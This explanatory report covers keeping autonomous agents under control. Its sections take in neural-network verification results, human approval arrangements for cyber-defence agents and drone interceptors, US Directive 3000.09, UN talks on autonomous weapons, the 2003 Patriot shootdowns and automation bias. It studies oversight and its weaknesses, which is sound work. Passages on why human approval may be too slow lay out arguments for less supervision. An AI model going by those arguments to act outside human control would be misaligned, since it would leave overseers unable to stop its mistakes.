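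A parallel programme in April 2026, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. It also put another company's agent on the X-62A, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. If rules work with agents from different developers, engineers could check them once and keep them when the agent changes. The announcement does not report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

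### Proving what a neural network will do

Engineers can also try to prove that the network never proposes a forbidden action. A verification tool takes a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have. It then looks for either a proof that the property holds for every input in the range or a counterexample.

Consider a tiny network that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and calculates

output = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

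The tool has to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. If it bounds the two terms separately, the first can be as large as 1 and the second as small as 0, so the upper bound on the output is 1, which is too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the range of x at 0.5. If x is below 0.5, the second term is zero and the output is x, which is less than 0.5. If x is 0.5 or more, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. Both results are below 0.6, so the property holds. Large networks can require a vast number of such splits, so tools use better bounds to avoid most of them.

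Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools. The problems included these:

| Network | Number of parameters | What the tools check |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a controlled quadcopter | 275 | Stability within a limited region |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Safety rules throughout a bounded space with two to six dimensions |
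| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turning advice over ranges of five inputs |
| Image classifier | 138 million | Whether limited changes to pixels can change the label |

The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

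These results show that a network's size alone doesn't determine what a tool can prove about it. The image classifier is by far the largest network in the table, but the tools check only limited changes to particular pictures. The control problems use much smaller networks and cover many more of the situations a controller might face.

A CAGE 2 policy of the size described earlier has about 117,000 parameters, fewer than some of the networks in the competition. A tool might be able to prove that the policy never ranks restoring the operational server first when that server shows no alerts. Proving this for every combination of alerts could still be difficult.

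To prove that the attacker never disrupts the factory, the tool would need a model of what the attacker does over many steps and how the network responds, because the outcome depends on both. The safety certificates in the competition include the motion of the controlled system for this reason, but those systems have at most six dimensions. A proof about an interceptor's policy would also need a model of the aircraft and its target, and it would not cover camera errors.

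A proof also applies only to the network the tool checked. Engineers who retrain the policy have to verify it again, but they can keep the same shield or backup controller as long as its model and rules still hold.

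## Which decisions stay with people?

People still have to choose the rules that a checker enforces, such as a ban on isolating the payroll server, and decide how much the agent may do within them. They can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong, or set limits and let it act freely within them.

### How much time and information people need

| Arrangement | When the person has to decide | What the person has to know |
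|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Before it is too late for the action to work | Enough about this target or machine to disagree with the system |
| Can stop the system | Between the start of a mistaken action and the harm | What the system is doing, and signs that it is wrong |
| Sets bounds beforehand | Hours or days earlier | Where, when and against what the system may act, and who else might be there |

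Suppose 20 drones arrive within a minute, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one. If the operator has to approve every launch, the defence can engage four drones and the other 16 get past. If the system launches unless the operator objects, it can engage all 20. But the operator can still check only four, so if one of the 20 is actually an uninvolved aircraft, the operator has only about a one-in-five chance of checking it in time.

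Setting bounds before an attack takes no time during it, but the people who set them have to foresee what might happen. A rule that lets interceptors attack anything in a closed block of airspace would also let them attack an ambulance helicopter that flies into it.

Automated network defenders can often act before a person reviews the decision, because many of their actions are reversible. An interceptor can't undo hitting the wrong aircraft. An analyst who takes five minutes to review an alert is too slow to stop an intruder who moves to another system in 27 seconds. The defender could isolate the laptop immediately and reconnect it if the analyst disagrees, so a false alarm would stop one person from working for five minutes. For a hospital's records server, five minutes offline might be too long, so the defender should ask the analyst first.

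Lohn and colleagues recommend matching an agent's authority to the risk of its decisions, perhaps with defined levels like those for self-driving cars. They also want agents to give operators an accurate, up-to-date picture of the network and to log the reasons for each action they take, since people may only be able to review fast decisions afterwards. For slower attacks, there is a good case for asking a person first, because people disrupted the ADS-24 network far less than the learned agents did.

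### Who decides to launch an interceptor

Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes a test in late September at a disused Dutch airbase. Software from Intelic, an Amsterdam company, combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras to identify a mock target as an attack. A reconnaissance drone then confirmed this with image recognition. A person made the final decision to launch the interceptor, although Intelic's chief executive said the process could be fully autonomous.

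In Ukraine, people make the decision at different points in different systems. In *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, a New York Times report published in Spanish, Varenikova describes watching a demonstration by the manufacturer SkyFall. The AI spotted a decoy before the pilot could and marked it on the screen. The pilot flew the interceptor closer until the decoy's outline was clear, told the system to follow it, and let go of the controls. Once the interceptor was close enough, the pilot pressed a button to order the strike.

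In a system from another company, MaXon, an operator only selects a target and authorises the attack. The system then guides the interceptor to the target, identifies it and strikes. Ukraine's defence minister said this automates 95% of the process. MaXon's operator approves the attack before the interceptor has identified anything, whereas SkyFall's pilot sees the target up close first. Seeing the target up close could stop an interceptor from chasing the wrong object, although it might not have helped in the outdoor tests, where the people on the ground were mistaken too.

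Varenikova reports that SkyFall is also testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. One reason is that the company can build 50,000 interceptors a month but finds it harder to train enough pilots. More automation could let one pilot supervise several missions. SkyFall has counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions in total.

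None of these accounts mentions reinforcement learning. SkyFall trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions, and dozens of companies use the same videos to teach their systems to recognise Shaheds. Learning to recognise a drone from videos is different from reinforcement learning, in which a system would learn how to chase one by trial and error. Manufacturers may use reinforcement learning without announcing it, but there seems to be no public evidence that any interceptor in service uses it.

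### The American directive

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not require a person to approve every shot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may track them, time the shot and guide itself to them.
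- An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

By these definitions, MaXon's system would probably be semi-autonomous, because an operator picks the drone. SkyFall's automatic launcher would probably be autonomous if it also chose its targets. Telling a system to attack any Shahed it finds would not count as selecting a target, because a type of target is too general under the directive.

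The United States normally requires approval from three senior officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and again before it is used. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they target equipment and provide local defence against attacks that leave little time to respond or overwhelm a defence by numbers. They must also protect an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. An interceptor that protected a base from drones could therefore choose its own targets without this review, as long as an operator could stop it.

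The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on how often the weapon makes mistakes. Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic tests, including tests against opponents who adapt. The drone interceptors described earlier have faced such opponents only in simulation or small indoor arenas. Exempt weapons must also keep each engagement within the time and area the operator intended. If they can't, they must break it off or request new instructions.

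Learned policies raise a further difficulty because developers can retrain them often. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if changes to its algorithms take it outside what the officials approved. The directive does not specify how much retraining would take a weapon outside that approval. Two policies with the same network and reward can behave quite differently, so engineers would have to test the new policy's behaviour to judge the change.

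The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

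Other US policy is moving towards less human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected shift from people starting each action to AI starting actions while people monitor them, and says the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

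Congress may add its own limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people. The House has passed its version, but the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish the bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

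Supervision requires staff and equipment as well as rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The agency asked officials on ten military AI projects whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and three did not know. The Pentagon office that helps teach its guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

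### The United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Existing humanitarian law still applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

States have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should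 be binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Ukraine, which has perhaps the strongest reason to want automated interceptors, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

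These positions are compatible, because a treaty could treat interceptors differently from weapons aimed at people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. An interceptor that attacks only uncrewed drones would avoid the prohibition on targeting people, but the one on unpredictable behavior could be harder to avoid if the interceptor uses a learned policy. Van Hamersveld and colleagues could measure how often their interceptor reached its target but could not explain its rudder movements. Negotiators would have to decide whether "unpredictable" refers to the individual movements or to where the weapon goes and what it hits.

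### Rules for network defenders

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't limit what a network defender may do. The European Union's AI Act, a civilian law adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including safety components of critical digital infrastructure. But according to its introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply to most network defenders.

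An EU regulation from 2015 is more relevant to networks that serve the public. It allows internet providers to block traffic to protect a network's security, but only for as long as necessary. This limit applies whether a person or a program does the blocking, and a defender that reconnects people promptly after a false alarm would be more likely to comply. No general rule seems to list the actions a network defender may take without a person's approval, so most organisations decide for themselves.

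### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003 it relied on automation that engineers had programmed, not on machine learning. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members.

According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The operators checked for a signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, received none, and fired in self-defence as their rules allowed. The board found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, given the weapons Iraq was known to have.

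A person approved this launch, and the crew had about a minute to decide. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the fullest picture of the airspace. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew's approval added little protection because they had almost no information they could use to question the computer.

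Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war in which most aircraft overhead were friendly. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

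Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main month of fighting, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the computer had recognised every missile and had mistaken a friendly aircraft for one just once in 10,000 sorties, so that it was right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time. It would have raised about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. Operators who trusted every warning would have fired on about four friendly aircraft.

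### Do people notice when the system is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 by asking students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended responses. The computer was usually right, but the students without it monitored the instruments better overall. Those with the computer missed problems it didn't flag, and followed wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

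We can't infer from students in a simulator how often a trained air-defence crew would make these mistakes, but professional pilots made both kinds of error in a related study that Mosier's group published in 1998. Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, suggests that a little knowledge of AI can lead people to rely on it too much. In a military identification task, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little over-relied on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

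Supervision may still be useful, but these results show that developers should test it together with the agent. During exercises, they could insert mistakes, such as a friendly aircraft labeled as hostile, and count how many the operator stops. They should also count how many correct actions the operator blocks, since someone who rejects everything would stop every mistake. If the agent and operator together do no better than the agent alone, requiring the operator's approval isn't making the system safer.

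### When waiting lets the attack succeed

Requiring approval can also cause harm if the delay makes the defence fail. According to Intelic's chief executive, a commander sometimes has only a few seconds to decide whether to fire on a jet-powered drone. The last part of the chase is faster still, and Russian drones have begun to manoeuvre to avoid interceptors. One person interviewed in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* argued that software can respond better than a pilot, who relies on a delayed connection and can't feel gusts of wind.

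That is a strong argument for automating the steering, but a weaker one for automating the decision to attack. An operator can choose the target when radar first detects it and leave the chase to the interceptor. Much of the delay before launch comes from people passing messages to each other, sometimes through chat apps and phone calls. An Intelic engineer said that replacing this communication with automated systems saves minutes. If software sends the radar track and the camera image to the operator immediately, the operator can spend some of those minutes checking the target.

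This doesn't solve the problem of 20 drones arriving at once. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses it by allowing an operator to select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A single decision could then cover all 20 drones, and the system would still count as semi-autonomous. But if an uninvolved aircraft is flying among them, the operator has approved an attack on that too, unless the interceptor can distinguish it from the drones.
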